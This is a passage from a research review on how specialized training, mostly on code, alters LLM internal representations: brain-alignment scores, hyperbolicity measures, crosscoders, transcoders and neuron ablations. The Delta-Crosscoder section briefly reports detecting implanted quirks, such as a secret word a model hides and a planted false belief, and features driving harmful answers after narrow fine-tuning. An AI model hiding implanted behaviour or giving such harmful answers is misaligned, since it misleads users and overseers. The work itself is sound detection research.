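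The brain recordings came from 62 people who read or listened to English texts. As in Parra's experiments, a regression predicted this activity from hidden states, here separately for each expert. Sourati and colleagues then ranked the six experts for each brain region by how much better they predicted activity inside the region than outside it, compared with the average expert. If $r_i$ is the rank of the expert that matches region $i$, the main score is

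$$D = 3.5-\frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6} r_i$$

If ranks were random, the average would be 3.5 and $D$ would be 0. For prompted Llama 3 on one dataset, $D$ was 1.56, so the matching expert had an average rank of about 1.9. The third dataset uses five brain networks instead of six regions, so its chance rank is 3.

$D$ was positive in all 18 combinations of model, method and dataset, and significant in 12 when compared with every possible assignment of experts to regions. Fine-tuning or prompting a model towards a subject thus tended to shift its hidden states in the direction expected from the brain region for that subject.

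Sourati and colleagues used five controls to check whether other changes had the same effect. They added LoRA weights with random values, trained six models on the same mixture of all subjects, and wrote prompts for irrelevant specialities such as restoring typewriters. They also fine-tuned models on texts in unusual styles such as pirate English, and gave models a list of words from each subject without telling them to act as an expert.

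On average, the experts scored at the 94th percentile of the results from models trained on the same mixture, and 14 of the 18 combinations were above the 95th. The models trained on different styles differed from one another nearly four times as much as the experts did, but their differences did not fall in the matching brain regions. Word lists came closer, matching or beating the expert prompts in two of nine comparisons. Both were with Qwen, whose prompted experts also wrote the least specialized text.

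A larger geometric change does not necessarily improve a model's match to brain regions. Fine-tuning moved the six experts between 1.4 and 6.8 times further apart than prompting did, as measured by CKA, yet neither method matched the brain regions consistently better. Among fine-tuned models, larger differences between the experts' predictions were associated with a worse match (a correlation of −0.55). The better method also varied by subject. The prompted spatial expert matched its brain region while the fine-tuned one was at chance, but fine-tuning did better for numerical content.

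The change seems to extend beyond passages about the expert's own subject. For prompted Llama 3, restricting the test to parts of the story about a region's subject did not improve the match. A model prompted towards social content apparently represents the whole story somewhat differently. This makes the study relevant to general concepts, although it does not track any one concept such as fear.

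The effects are small, however. The matching expert's advantage in its own region was at most 0.0065 in the correlation between predicted and actual activity, and usually below 0.002. The score compares experts only with one another, so it does not establish that a social expert predicts the social region better than the original model. For Llama 3, whole-brain accuracy rose by only 0.1% with prompting and 1.0% with fine-tuning, and neither increase was significant.

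A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so the structure it brings out must already be present in the general model. Sourati and colleagues suggest that specialization amplifies this structure, which may be true for training on tens of thousands of examples but not for training on trillions of tokens of code. They also chose fine-tuned versions that still predicted ordinary text almost as well as the original, which made a large loss of general concepts less likely from the start.

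Training from scratch had a more drastic effect in Parra's experiments, where code-trained networks matched brain activity no better overall than untrained ones. A second comparison, which did not require fitting a regression, correlated the dissimilarities between sentences in the network with those in the brain. On the set of 243 sentences, the correlation peaked at 0.14 for networks trained on stories and at no more than 0.07 for those trained on code. On two other datasets, though, networks trained on machine code had the highest correlation. Brain recordings are thus a useful check on geometry, but the check needs more than one dataset.

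Parra also found that different kinds of code led to different geometries for the same English sentences. In the later layers, CKA was 0.62 between networks trained on C and on assembly, 0.50 between Python and C, and only 0.23 between Python and machine code. Training on code alone evidently does not lead to one typical arrangement of general concepts, at least in networks this small, so results from a model trained mostly on Python may not hold for one trained mostly on C.

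### Tree-likeness and the hyperbolicity atlas

Distances among hidden states might also show whether a model arranges concepts in a hierarchy, such as *spaniel* under *dog* under *animal*. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* looks for a related pattern among the tokens of a single prompt. It covers ten models and four sets of prompts: mathematics problems (MATH500), programming problems (HumanEval), sentences with an ambiguous pronoun (WinoGrande) and general questions (TruthfulQA).

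Its measure uses four points at a time. Four points can be split into two pairs in three ways. For each split, add the distance within one pair to the distance within the other, and call the three sums $s_{(1)}\le s_{(2)}\le s_{(3)}$, from smallest to largest. Then

$$\delta=\frac{s_{(3)}-s_{(2)}}{2},\qquad \delta_{\text{rel}}=\frac{\delta}{\text{diameter}}$$

where the diameter is the largest distance between any two points in the set. If the distances are path lengths along the branches of a tree, the two largest sums are always equal and $\delta$ is 0. For example, suppose *fear* and *terror* are 2 apart, *loop* and *array* are 2 apart, and every emotion is 6 from every programming term. The sums are 4, 12 and 12, so these four words fit a tree perfectly.

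No tree has path lengths that exactly match the distances between the corners of a square. If the sides have length 1, each pair of opposite sides sums to 2, and the two diagonals sum to $2\sqrt2$, or about 2.83. Half the difference is 0.414, and dividing that by the diagonal, 1.414, gives a $\delta_{\text{rel}}$ of 0.293.

The atlas samples 2,000 such quadruples of tokens for each prompt and layer, using Euclidean distances between hidden states. The table shows the medians it reports for the last layer of four 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models.

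| Prompts | Base | Instruct | Coder-Instruct | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 0.549 | 0.476 | 0.474 | 0.600 |
| HumanEval | 0.676 | 0.539 | 0.438 | 0.694 |
| WinoGrande | 0.648 | 0.539 | 0.484 | 0.644 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.604 | 0.471 | 0.472 | 0.624 |

More than half of the drop on programming problems that the atlas attributes to code specialization already appears without it. The score falls from 0.676 in the base model to 0.539 in the ordinary instruct model and 0.438 in the coder model. The remaining gap of 0.101 between the two instruct versions could come from the coder model's code-heavy post-training rather than its pretraining. On TruthfulQA and WinoGrande, the two versions differ by only 0.001 and 0.055, respectively.

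The mathematics model can be compared more cleanly with the base model because neither is an instruct version. It scores 0.004 lower on WinoGrande, 0.020 higher on TruthfulQA and 0.051 higher on mathematics problems. If these numbers measured tree-likeness, specialization in mathematics would have barely changed how general prompts are arranged and would have made mathematics problems slightly less tree-like.

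A more basic problem is that the reported numbers cannot be the quantity the paper defines. For Euclidean distances, $\delta_{\text{rel}}$ cannot exceed 0.293, the value for a square, and every median in the table is higher.

To see why, express all distances as fractions of the diameter, so that none is greater than 1. Let $p$ and $q$ be the two distances in the largest sum, with $p\ge q$. Let $a$ and $c$ be the distances in one of the other sums, and $b$ and $d$ those in the third. Ptolemy's inequality, which holds for any four points in Euclidean space, states that $pq\le ac+bd$. The product of two numbers is at most the square of half their sum, and neither $a+c$ nor $b+d$ is greater than $s_{(2)}$. Therefore

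$$pq\;\le\; ac+bd\;\le\;\frac{s_{(2)}^2}{4}+\frac{s_{(2)}^2}{4}=\frac{s_{(2)}^2}{2}$$

so $s_{(2)}\ge\sqrt{2pq}$, and

$$s_{(3)}-s_{(2)}\;\le\;p+q-\sqrt{2pq}$$

If $q$ is at least half of $p$, the right-hand side is greatest when both equal 1, where it is $2-\sqrt2$. If $q$ is less than half of $p$, the triangle inequality gives a lower limit. Going from one end of $p$ to the other through either of the remaining points takes at least $p$, so $a+b+c+d\ge 2p$ and $s_{(2)}\ge p$. The difference is then at most $q$, which is below 0.5. In both cases

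$$\delta_{\text{rel}}\;\le\;\frac{2-\sqrt2}{2}\approx 0.293$$

Averaging over quadruples or taking their maximum cannot raise this limit, yet the medians in the atlas range from 0.310 to 0.996, with the highest in the middle layers. The step $s_{(2)}\ge p$ also shows that $\delta_{\text{rel}}$ cannot exceed 0.5 for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so a non-Euclidean metric would not explain values near 1 either.

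A missing factor of two could explain only some of the scores above the Euclidean limit. *Hyperbolic Image Embeddings* (Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova et al., 2019) defines the relative measure as $2\delta/\text{diameter}$, which runs from 0 to 1 for distances in general. Doubling raises the Euclidean limit to about 0.586, which would allow the coder and instruct models' scores on programming problems, but not the base model's 0.676 or the values above 0.99 in the middle layers. The image features in that paper, measured with Euclidean distances, scored between 0.17 and 0.26, well within the limit.

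*A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* treats 1 as the top of its scale and suggests that values near 1 arise because middle layers combine many kinds of information that no single tree can fit. Its description of the method does not resolve the contradiction. A follow-up on 50 programming problems contains the same contradiction. After scaling all hidden states to the same length, it reports a difference of 0.308 between the base and coder models on the code they generated, although the formula allows no difference above 0.293.

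The program behind these results may have consistently computed some other quantity. If so, the differences between models, including the drop after instruction tuning, could be real, but their meaning is unknown. The atlas also mentions a control with random weights, which suggests that the numbers depend on what a model has learned. They may still not measure tree structure, so they do not establish whether code training makes hidden states more or less tree-like.

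Repeating the measurement would take fairly little compute because it involves no training, and the models are public. Researchers could first check that their program gives 0.293 for the corners of a square, then compare the base versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on the same general prompts.

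## Changes in individual features and neurons

A model's representation of a single concept can weaken or change direction with little effect on CKA or average cosine similarity. Researchers can find such changes by splitting the hidden states of two related models into features and comparing the features one by one. Most of these studies compare a model with a lightly fine-tuned version of itself, so they provide more evidence about small changes than about the effect of training on trillions of tokens of code.

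### How a crosscoder compares two models

A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a sparse autoencoder that uses a single dictionary of features for two models. Give both models the same text $x$, and let $h^A(x)$ be the parent's hidden state at some layer and $h^B(x)$ the descendant's. The crosscoder uses both to compute how active each feature $j$ is:

$$f_j(x)=\max\big(0,\; e_j^A\cdot h^A(x)+e_j^B\cdot h^B(x)+b_j\big)$$

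where $e_j^A$ and $e_j^B$ are learned vectors and $b_j$ is a learned number. It then reconstructs each hidden state from these shared activations, but with a separate decoder vector for each model:

$$\tilde h^A(x)=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^A+b^A,\qquad \tilde h^B(x)=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^B+b^B$$

A feature for fear thus has one activation for each text but two decoder vectors, $d^A$ for the parent and $d^B$ for the descendant. If the feature helps to reconstruct only one model's hidden states, its decoder vector for the other model should shrink towards zero during training. The usual score compares the two lengths:

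$$\Delta_j=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\lVert d_j^B\rVert-\lVert d_j^A\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^A\rVert,\lVert d_j^B\rVert)}\right)$$

If the two vectors for fear both have length 2, $\Delta$ is 0.5. If the parent's has length 0.1 and the descendant's has length 2, $\Delta$ is 0.975, and with the lengths reversed it is 0.025. By convention, features with a $\Delta$ between 0.4 and 0.6 are shared, those above 0.9 are specific to the descendant, and those below 0.1 are specific to the parent. A general concept that a code model had lost would be specific to the parent. These cut-offs suit a parent and its descendant better than other pairs. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared two models of different designs and found no clear division into three groups.

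Because $\Delta$ ignores direction, a feature can count as shared even if its vector points a different way in each model. The score therefore helps determine whether a concept is present in a model, but gives little information about how the model represents it.

Training must also keep the number of active features small, and there are two common ways to do this. For each feature, an L1 crosscoder adds a penalty to the training loss proportional to $f_j(x)\,(\lVert d_j^A\rVert+\lVert d_j^B\rVert)$. A BatchTopK crosscoder keeps only the strongest features in each batch of texts, for instance an average of 100 per text, and sets the rest to zero instead of using this penalty.

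### A general model and its medical descendant

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) mainly studies the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small general model from Google. An appendix compares the chat version, Gemma-2-2b-it, with Meditron3-Gemma2-2B, a medically trained descendant. Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on hidden states from 50 million tokens of chat and 39 million tokens of medical text.

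The L1 crosscoder marked 246 features as specific to the medical model, while the BatchTopK crosscoder marked none. Of the 246, 235 (95.5%) failed a check meant to rule out features that the general model also encodes. A researcher using only the L1 crosscoder would have concluded that medical training created hundreds of new features, when nearly all of them were probably already in the general model.

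The check, called latent scaling, takes a feature's activations and its decoder vector for the medical model, and finds the multiple of them that best fits the general model's hidden states:

$$\beta_j^A=\arg\min_\beta\sum_i\big\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^B-h^A(x_i)\big\rVert^2,\qquad \nu_j=\frac{\beta_j^A}{\beta_j^B}$$

$\beta_j^B$ is the same quantity for the medical model. A ratio $\nu$ near 0 means the feature is specific to the medical model, and one near 1 means both models have it to the same degree. Minder and colleagues counted a feature as falsely marked if its ratio was above 0.6.

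### Why shared concepts can look new

Two artifacts of the L1 penalty explain these errors. In complete shrinkage, the penalty reduces a decoder vector to zero even though the model encodes the concept. Suppose a feature for fever contributes a vector of length 1 to the medical model's hidden states and one of length 0.4 to the general model's. The correct $\Delta$ is 0.8, too low to mark the feature as medical. A simplified crosscoder that minimizes half the squared error plus 0.4 times the length of each contribution would shorten both contributions by 0.4, leaving 0.6 for the medical model and zero for the general one. This raises $\Delta$ to 1, so the fever feature wrongly appears to be new in the medical model.

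Latent decoupling is harder to spot because the crosscoder reconstructs both models correctly. Suppose both models encode fever along the same direction, with length 1, but activate it in slightly different texts. The general model also activates it for the phrase "election fever", and the medical model also activates it for a bare thermometer reading.

An ideal crosscoder would use three features for fever: one for texts where both models represent it, one for texts where only the general model does, and one for texts where only the medical model does. A crosscoder can also use just two features, one for all texts where the general model represents fever and one for all texts where the medical model does. The table compares these solutions, assuming every activation equals 1.

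| Text | Models that register fever | L1 penalty, either solution | Active features, three-feature solution | Active features, two-feature solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Election fever gripped the city" | General | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "The child had a fever" | Both | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| "Paracetamol brought the fever down" | Both | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| "Temp. 39.5 °C" | Medical | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 6 | 4 | 6 |

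The two-feature and three-feature solutions have identical reconstructions and the same L1 penalty, so the loss of an L1 crosscoder does not favour the ideal three-feature solution. If the crosscoder learns two features, the one for the medical model has a $\Delta$ of 1, although the general model encodes fever along the same direction. Latent scaling detects this error because the feature is active in three texts and the general model represents fever in two of them, so $\nu$ is 2/3, above the cut-off of 0.6. A BatchTopK crosscoder limits the number of active features, so its training favours the three-feature solution as long as its dictionary has room.

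Minder and colleagues found signs of decoupling between the base and chat versions of Gemma. In the L1 crosscoder, 109 chat-specific features each had a base-specific counterpart with a similar decoder vector (cosine similarity above 0.9). In about 60% of these pairs, the two features were mostly active in different contexts. The two models seem to encode these concepts in the same form but use them in different contexts. A probe trained and tested on a single kind of text could miss this change.

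The BatchTopK crosscoder's result for the medical model also needs some caution. No feature passed the cut-off on length, so the crosscoder could not have marked any falsely, but it may have missed some because this kind is biased towards shared features. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, is favoured over a specific feature that reduces it by 1.0 in one model. Latent scaling gave 13 features a ratio below 0.2 and 55 a ratio below 0.4, so a few may be specific to medicine after all. If the dictionary had 73,728 features, as in the main comparison, these are 0.02% and 0.07% of it, compared with 0.3% for the 246 features from the L1 crosscoder.

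For general concepts, features specific to the parent matter more, because they could be concepts that the descendant has lost. Minder and colleagues give no count of these for the medical model. For the chat model, the BatchTopK crosscoder marked only 5 features as specific to the base model, compared with 1,437 in the L1 crosscoder. It classed 62,373 as shared, but the two decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9 in only 61% of those. Chat training seems to have removed very few features and changed the direction of more of them, at least in the one middle layer they studied.

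A concept may also be present in the model but missing from the dictionary. When Minder and colleagues tried to turn the base model's hidden states into the chat model's, the part that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct contributed at least as much as the features, averaged over whole responses.

### What reasoning training changes

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, look for features of the change itself. Their main pair is Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a descendant trained to write out long chains of reasoning before it answers. They keep the reasoning model's attention layers but put back the mathematics model's MLP layers, and add a small sparse network $T$ beside each one:

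$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \mathrm{MLP}_{\text{base}}(h)+T(h)$$

They train only $T$, to make the combined model reproduce the reasoning model's hidden states and outputs. Each feature of $T$ therefore represents inputs on which the two models' MLP layers give systematically different results. In the version they examined, an average of 1.4 features were active per token. Sparse networks that imitate a whole MLP layer typically need 20 to 200, so the change is small compared with the computation that stayed the same.

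Hu and colleagues used a language model to sort the features by the texts that activate them. About 48% concerned general language, such as punctuation and common words, 37% concerned mathematics, science or code, and only 9% concerned reasoning itself. General-language features were the largest group that changed, even though the training data were reasoning transcripts.

Removing the general-language features lowered average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks by 2.7 points, about as much as removing the reasoning features did (2.9 points), although there were five times as many of them. The model's self-interruptions with words like "wait" depended on only about 2.5% of all features. Without these features, the combined model wrote "wait" a tenth as often and its answers were about half as long, but its accuracy fell on only one of the four benchmarks.

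However, these percentages are shares of the changes, not of everything the model encodes. Hu and colleagues point out that a feature of $T$ can also reflect a minor change, such as an MLP layer writing its old output in a slightly rotated direction. Their general-language group consists largely of punctuation and everyday words, and they trained $T$ only on reasoning transcripts. The study is good evidence that specialized training alters how a model processes ordinary language, but it does not show what happens to a concept such as fear, which rarely appears in solutions to mathematics problems.

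### Small changes from narrow fine-tuning

A crosscoder's preference for shared features becomes a serious problem when fine-tuning changes only a few things. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore reserve 80% of the dictionary for features that are not shared, and add a term to the training loss that makes these features predict the difference between the models:

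$$\mathcal L_\Delta=\Big\lVert \big(h^B-h^A\big)-\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{reserved}} f_j\,\big(d_j^B-d_j^A\big)\Big\rVert^2$$

They also trained on each model's own answers to ordinary prompts, because the effects of fine-tuning tend to show there. They tested the method on ten models that other researchers had fine-tuned to have one peculiarity each, such as a false belief about baking or a secret word the model must not say. One to three features were usually enough to account for the peculiarity in each of the ten models. With ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders, they found a usable feature in at most five of the models.

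Many of these features also worked as steering vectors in the original model. One fine-tuned model had learned the claim that professional bakers heat the oven to 450°F for cakes. The original model's answers rejected this claim, but endorsed it when Kassem and colleagues added the feature's vector to the model's hidden states. The original model's later layers could evidently already respond to that direction, so fine-tuning didn't necessarily create a new form of encoding. The result doesn't show that the original model used the direction without this intervention.

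Narrow training data can change how strongly a model uses general features that have little to do with the field. In models fine-tuned on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, one changed feature controlled harmful answers on other subjects too, and another controlled how readily the model refused requests of any kind.

As a check, Kassem and colleagues applied the method to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The parent's share of the combined decoder length stayed between 0.492 and 0.506 for every reserved feature, so the method showed no false differences. The same test would be a sensible first step before comparing a general model with a code model.

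These studies do not establish a single figure for the share of features that specialized training changes. Kassem and colleagues examined only the three top-ranked features in each model, so their "one to three" is the number of features that explain a known peculiarity, not the total number that changed. The medical comparison counts only features that seem to exist in one model and not the other, and Hu and colleagues classify changes they had already isolated. Across the results, wholly new features are rare, while changes to existing features are common and affect some general features.

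### Features that fade or turn

Why would a feature weaken when a model moves on to new data? Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, treat each feature as a vector $\phi_i$ that further training can shorten or rotate. Either change can make the feature harder to tell apart from others. They measure this with the feature's allocated capacity,

$$C_i=\frac{(\phi_i\cdot\phi_i)^2}{\sum_j(\phi_i\cdot\phi_j)^2}$$

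which is 1 if the vector is perpendicular to all the others, and lower if it overlaps with them. Suppose that *fear* and *error* have vectors of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees, and that there are no other features. Each then has a capacity of 0.8. If *fear* fades to half its length, its own capacity falls to 0.5, while that of *error* rises to 0.94. A later layer that tries to read *fear* now picks up more interference from *error*.

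Later layers can also fail to read a feature that is still clearly represented. If the direction for *fear* rotates but the layers that use it do not adjust, they still read along the old direction. Masip and colleagues call this readout misalignment. It is easier to repair than a loss of capacity because a new readout can recover the feature, just as a newly trained probe can succeed where an old one fails.

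In a simplified model with known features and a single readout $w$ for the new task, they derive the average update to each feature during training:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi_i]=-\eta\Big(\sum_j (w\cdot\phi_j)\,\mathbb{E}[f_i f_j]-\mathbb{E}[y f_i]\Big)\,w$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, and $y$ is the correct answer. If feature $i$ is never active in the new data, both terms are zero and the feature does not change. The features most at risk are often active but contribute differently, or not at all, to the new task.

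For continued pretraining on code, this suggests that a concept is safer if code never activates it than if code activates it for another purpose. The concept of fear may survive rather well, while the gloomy sense of *dark*, which code might partly activate through phrases like *dark mode*, could degrade. But this reasoning relies on treating features as independent vectors. In a real network, many features depend on the same weights, so training can alter a feature that the new data never activate. Weight decay, a common technique that steadily shrinks weights, can also make unused features fade. When Masip and colleagues added layers to their simplified model, it forgot old tasks even if the new tasks shared no features with them.

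They also used a crosscoder to follow features in a small image model that learned to classify ten kinds of object, two at a time. Accuracy on earlier pairs dropped as training went on, mainly because the features used to classify them faded. Correcting the readout restored accuracy only for the first pair. In earlier layers, though, features gained capacity. The experiment was small and used images, and a second version of the task showed more overlap between features, so it is not clear that fading would also be the main cause of lost accuracy in a language model. The distinction still matters for code models, because a faded feature is much harder to recover than one that the readout no longer reads correctly.

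### English words inside code translation

*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) examines a general model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a code model, CodeLlama 7B. None of the crosscoder studies above compares these two kinds of model. Kargaran, Liu and colleagues gave both models four short examples of translation between two programming languages, then a new piece of code to translate, covering all 42 directions among seven languages.

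To follow the models' progress they used the logit lens, which applies the model's final step too early. Normally, a model converts only its last hidden state into a score for each token, using a table of weights $W_U$. The logit lens does this for the hidden state $h^{(\ell)}$ at any layer $\ell$:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}\big(h^{(\ell)}\big)=\mathrm{LayerNorm}\big[h^{(\ell)}\big]\,W_U$$

where LayerNorm is the model's usual rescaling of the vector. Kargaran and colleagues looked up the ten most probable tokens at each layer in a list of English words and in lists of keywords from 22 programming languages.

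In the first half of the layers, neither English words nor programming keywords had a noticeable probability. From about the middle, their probability rose quickly and at first exceeded that of the correct next token. In the last layers, it fell and the correct token overtook them. For example, when CodeLlama translated a loop from Java to Rust, its intermediate layers decoded to words such as *range*, *interval* and *until*, none of which is a keyword in either language. The correct output was two dots, Rust's symbol for a range.

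CodeLlama still seems to represent the general idea of a range along directions tied to English words, even when both the input and the output are code. The evidence for English in particular is weaker than it looks, because many of the English words are also programming keywords, and a list of English words is far longer than a list of keywords, which makes chance matches more likely. The logit lens also detects only directions that point towards some output token, so it could miss a concept encoded in another form.

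### Neurons specific to one language

Kargaran and colleagues also searched the MLP layers for neurons that respond mainly to one language, using English Wikipedia and code in 11 programming languages. For each neuron they measured the probability $p_z$ that it is active on text in language $z$, scaled these probabilities to add up to 1, and computed the entropy:

$$p'_z=\frac{p_z}{\sum_{u}p_{u}},\qquad H=-\sum_z p'_z\log p'_z$$

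A neuron that is active only on Python has an entropy of 0, while one equally active on all 12 languages has an entropy of log 12, or about 2.5. The researchers switched off the neurons with the lowest entropy for each language and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text in every language.

In Llama 3.1 8B, switching off a language's neurons usually hurt performance in that language more than in others, though the difference was small for similar languages such as Java and C#. In CodeLlama 7B, only the English neurons had a clearly specific effect. Kargaran and colleagues suspect that CodeLlama's programming languages share most of their neurons because its later training consisted mainly of code. If so, specialization increased the overlap between programming languages but left English prose distinct. The English neurons could be responding to punctuation or sentence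 structure, however, so the result does not show that CodeLlama kept any particular general concept.

The difference between the models may also have nothing to do with specialization, because they differ in other ways. CodeLlama 7B was built on Llama 2, while Llama 3.1 8B is a later model trained on 15 trillion tokens of general text and code, about six times as many as were used to train Llama 2 and CodeLlama combined. Newer general Llama models write better code than CodeLlama, so Llama 3.1 8B may well be better at coding.

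Another unmatched comparison suggests the opposite. In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, Yin, Gu and Shen (2025) studied a general model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a code model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They selected neurons by their estimated effect on the model's predictions as well as how often they were active. Switching off the Python neurons reduced the share of JavaScript problems solved from 40.9% to 9.2% in Llama, but only from 98.2% to 97.0% in Qwen. The code model therefore separated the two languages more than the general model did, although it is also four times as large and comes from another model family.

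Yin and colleagues also found the entropy method unreliable for code. When they switched off the Python neurons it picked out in Llama 3.1 8B, the model's Python score fell by only 8%, while its JavaScript score fell by 36%. A better test of Kargaran and colleagues' explanation would compare CodeLlama 7B with its actual parent, Llama 2 7B, and select neurons by their effect. It would also need to include ordinary prose on several subjects, since neither study looked for neurons that respond to a general concept within English.

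## What independently trained models share

Yin and colleagues compared neurons in Llama 3.1, a general model, with those in Qwen2.5-Coder, a code model from a different family. General models from different families also differ, so a gap between a general model and an unrelated code model is evidence of specialization only if it exceeds the usual gap between unrelated general models.

How much independently trained models usually differ depends on what is being compared. Two models may both encode fear but do so at different depths, or at the same depth but with different effects on the output. Only one of the recent studies that make such comparisons across model families includes domain-specialized models, and it covers only programming concepts. The others provide a baseline for how much models differ without domain specialization.

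### Programming constructs in two code models

Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, compared Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on 58 Python constructs and 57 Rust constructs, such as the *for* loop. Each construct had 50 prompts that used it and 50 "checker" prompts that contained the same keyword in another role, for example in a comment or a variable name. A neuron, here one number in the output of an MLP layer, counted as active if its absolute value was above 0.5. If $A$ is the set of neurons active on all prompts with the construct, and $B$ is the corresponding set for the checker prompts, then

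$$\text{concept fraction}=\frac{|A\setminus B|}{|A|}$$

If 200 neurons are active for real *for* loops, and 150 of them are also active when *for* appears in a comment, the concept fraction is 0.25.

The two models ranked the constructs similarly by this measure, with a rank correlation of 0.638 for Python and 0.673 for Rust. A construct's rank in one model accounts for a little over 40% of the variation in its rank in the other. The models differed in how they represented Python keywords with no nested body, such as *import* and *break*. In Qwen, these keywords had an average concept fraction of 0.314, compared with 0.090 for constructs with a nested body, such as loops. In DeepSeek, the two groups were almost level, at 0.144 and 0.151.

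Wilam suggests that the concept fraction depends on how ambiguous a keyword is. That would explain the agreement between the models, and also why Rust, with its stricter syntax, scored two to three times as high as Python in both. But some of the agreement could come from the prompts, since both models processed the same ones. A keyword could score high in any model if its checker prompts happen to look very different from its concept prompts. Running the same prompts through untrained networks would show how much the prompts contribute.

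The models differed much more in where the concept fraction was highest. In Qwen, which has 28 layers, it peaked at about layer 19 for Python and layer 17 for Rust, or 68% and 61% of the way through. In DeepSeek, which has 32 layers, it peaked at layers 6 to 7 for both languages, or 19 to 22% of the way through. Adjusting for the different number of layers widens the gap, because Qwen's peaks correspond to about layers 19 to 22 in DeepSeek.

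DeepSeek used the same neurons for equivalent Python and Rust constructs about twice as much as Qwen did. In Qwen, nine Rust keywords related to types and traits (behaviours that types can share) formed a tight cluster of neurons. Wilam did not detect this cluster in DeepSeek.

Both models are specialized for code, so these differences cannot show what code training does. Only Qwen2.5-Coder started from a general model, which could affect where the models process code, but so could differences in their architectures, data or random starting weights.

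### One threshold for two models

The gap in depth may partly come from using the same threshold of 0.5 for both models. Suppose a neuron outputs 0.6 for a real loop and 0.4 for the checker prompt, so it counts as specific to the loop. If another model's outputs are twice as large, the neuron outputs 1.2 and 0.8 and counts as active for both. If they are half as large, it counts as active for neither. The neuron distinguishes the two cases equally well in all three models.

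Activation scale can differ enormously between model families. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, report that the average variance per coordinate of the hidden states, among texts of the same kind, was about 0.01 in a Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in a Gemma model. A threshold of 0.5 would be about five standard deviations in the Llama model and less than a hundredth of one in the Gemma model. They studied different models from Wilam's and measured whole hidden states rather than MLP outputs, but their results show why a fixed threshold is risky.

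Two details suggest that the problem affects Wilam's results. In Qwen's late layers, nearly all neurons pass the threshold. In DeepSeek, almost none pass it before layers 10 to 12 for the six Python keywords Wilam examined most closely, yet the overall concept fraction peaks at layers 6 to 7. A fraction based on so few neurons is unreliable. For example, if only four neurons are active and two of them are silent on the checker prompts, the fraction is 0.5. If other constructs also have very few active neurons in those layers, DeepSeek's early peak could be largely noise. A difference in scale alone is a less likely explanation, because smaller outputs would tend to delay the peak.

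The late peak in Qwen has better support. Wilam switched off the construct-specific neurons one layer at a time and measured the effect on the probability of the expected token. For *import*, *try*, *while* and *assert*, the probability fell by roughly 3 to 5% more on concept prompts than on checker prompts, a clearly larger difference than switching off random neurons produced. The effect was strongest at layers 18 to 21. Two other constructs gave marginal results, and *break* failed the test. Wilam did not run this test on DeepSeek.

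Probes distinguished concept prompts from checker prompts with at least 97.6% accuracy at every layer of Qwen, so even in that model the peak does not mark where the information first appears. A fairer comparison of the two models would use probes in both, or count the same percentage of neurons as active at every layer.

### Similarity before and after training

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested whether 16 general models from eight families converge as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts. They used 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, and found that networks with random weights were more similar to one another than the trained models were.

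A smaller study, *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026), made the same comparison for one pair of general models, Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5-base. The table shows both studies' results for CKA and for the overlap between each input's nearest neighbours in the two models.

| Study | Measure | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
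| Usama and Chang | CKA | 0.612 | 0.864 |
| Usama and Chang | Nearest neighbours | 0.435 | 0.592 |
| Cárdenas Piepereit | CKA | 0.013–0.015 | 0.81–0.82 |
| Cárdenas Piepereit | Nearest neighbours | 0.18–0.30 | 0.05–0.06 |

The studies disagree about nearest neighbours, perhaps because they used different inputs. An untrained network mixes the vectors of a text's tokens roughly at random, so two long problems that share many words probably end up close together in any such network. Cárdenas Piepereit used pairs of related terms chosen to look different, so an untrained network had little overlap to preserve. The very low CKA of the trained pair may come from a few extremely large coordinates, which affect nearest neighbours less. The debiased CKA of Tang, Wu and colleagues was also higher for trained models than for untrained ones.

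Parra found that code-trained and story-trained networks were less similar to each other than two untrained networks were. Ordinary general models can also score below untrained ones, so this result alone is not evidence that code training did something unusual. The better evidence is that the story-trained networks were far more similar to one another.

Cárdenas Piepereit also reports that architecture predicted similarity better than the source of the training data. In the middle layers, three models that process text from left to right had a CKA of 0.16 to 0.42 with one another, but at most 0.11 with FLAN-T5, whose encoder processes text in both directions. When similarity was measured by nearest neighbours, the two ranges overlapped almost completely. The study cannot properly compare the effects of architecture and data, because all four models come from different companies. That would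 require pairs of models with the same training data but different architectures, and pairs with the same architecture but different training data.

Similarity also varies with how many of the models solve a problem. Usama and Chang found an average CKA of 0.897 on problems that at most four of 14 models solved, compared with 0.830 on those that at least ten solved. In mathematics, the harder problems had the lower average (0.76, compared with 0.89). A code model that answers fewer general questions correctly than its parent could therefore still have representations very similar to those of other models on the questions it fails.

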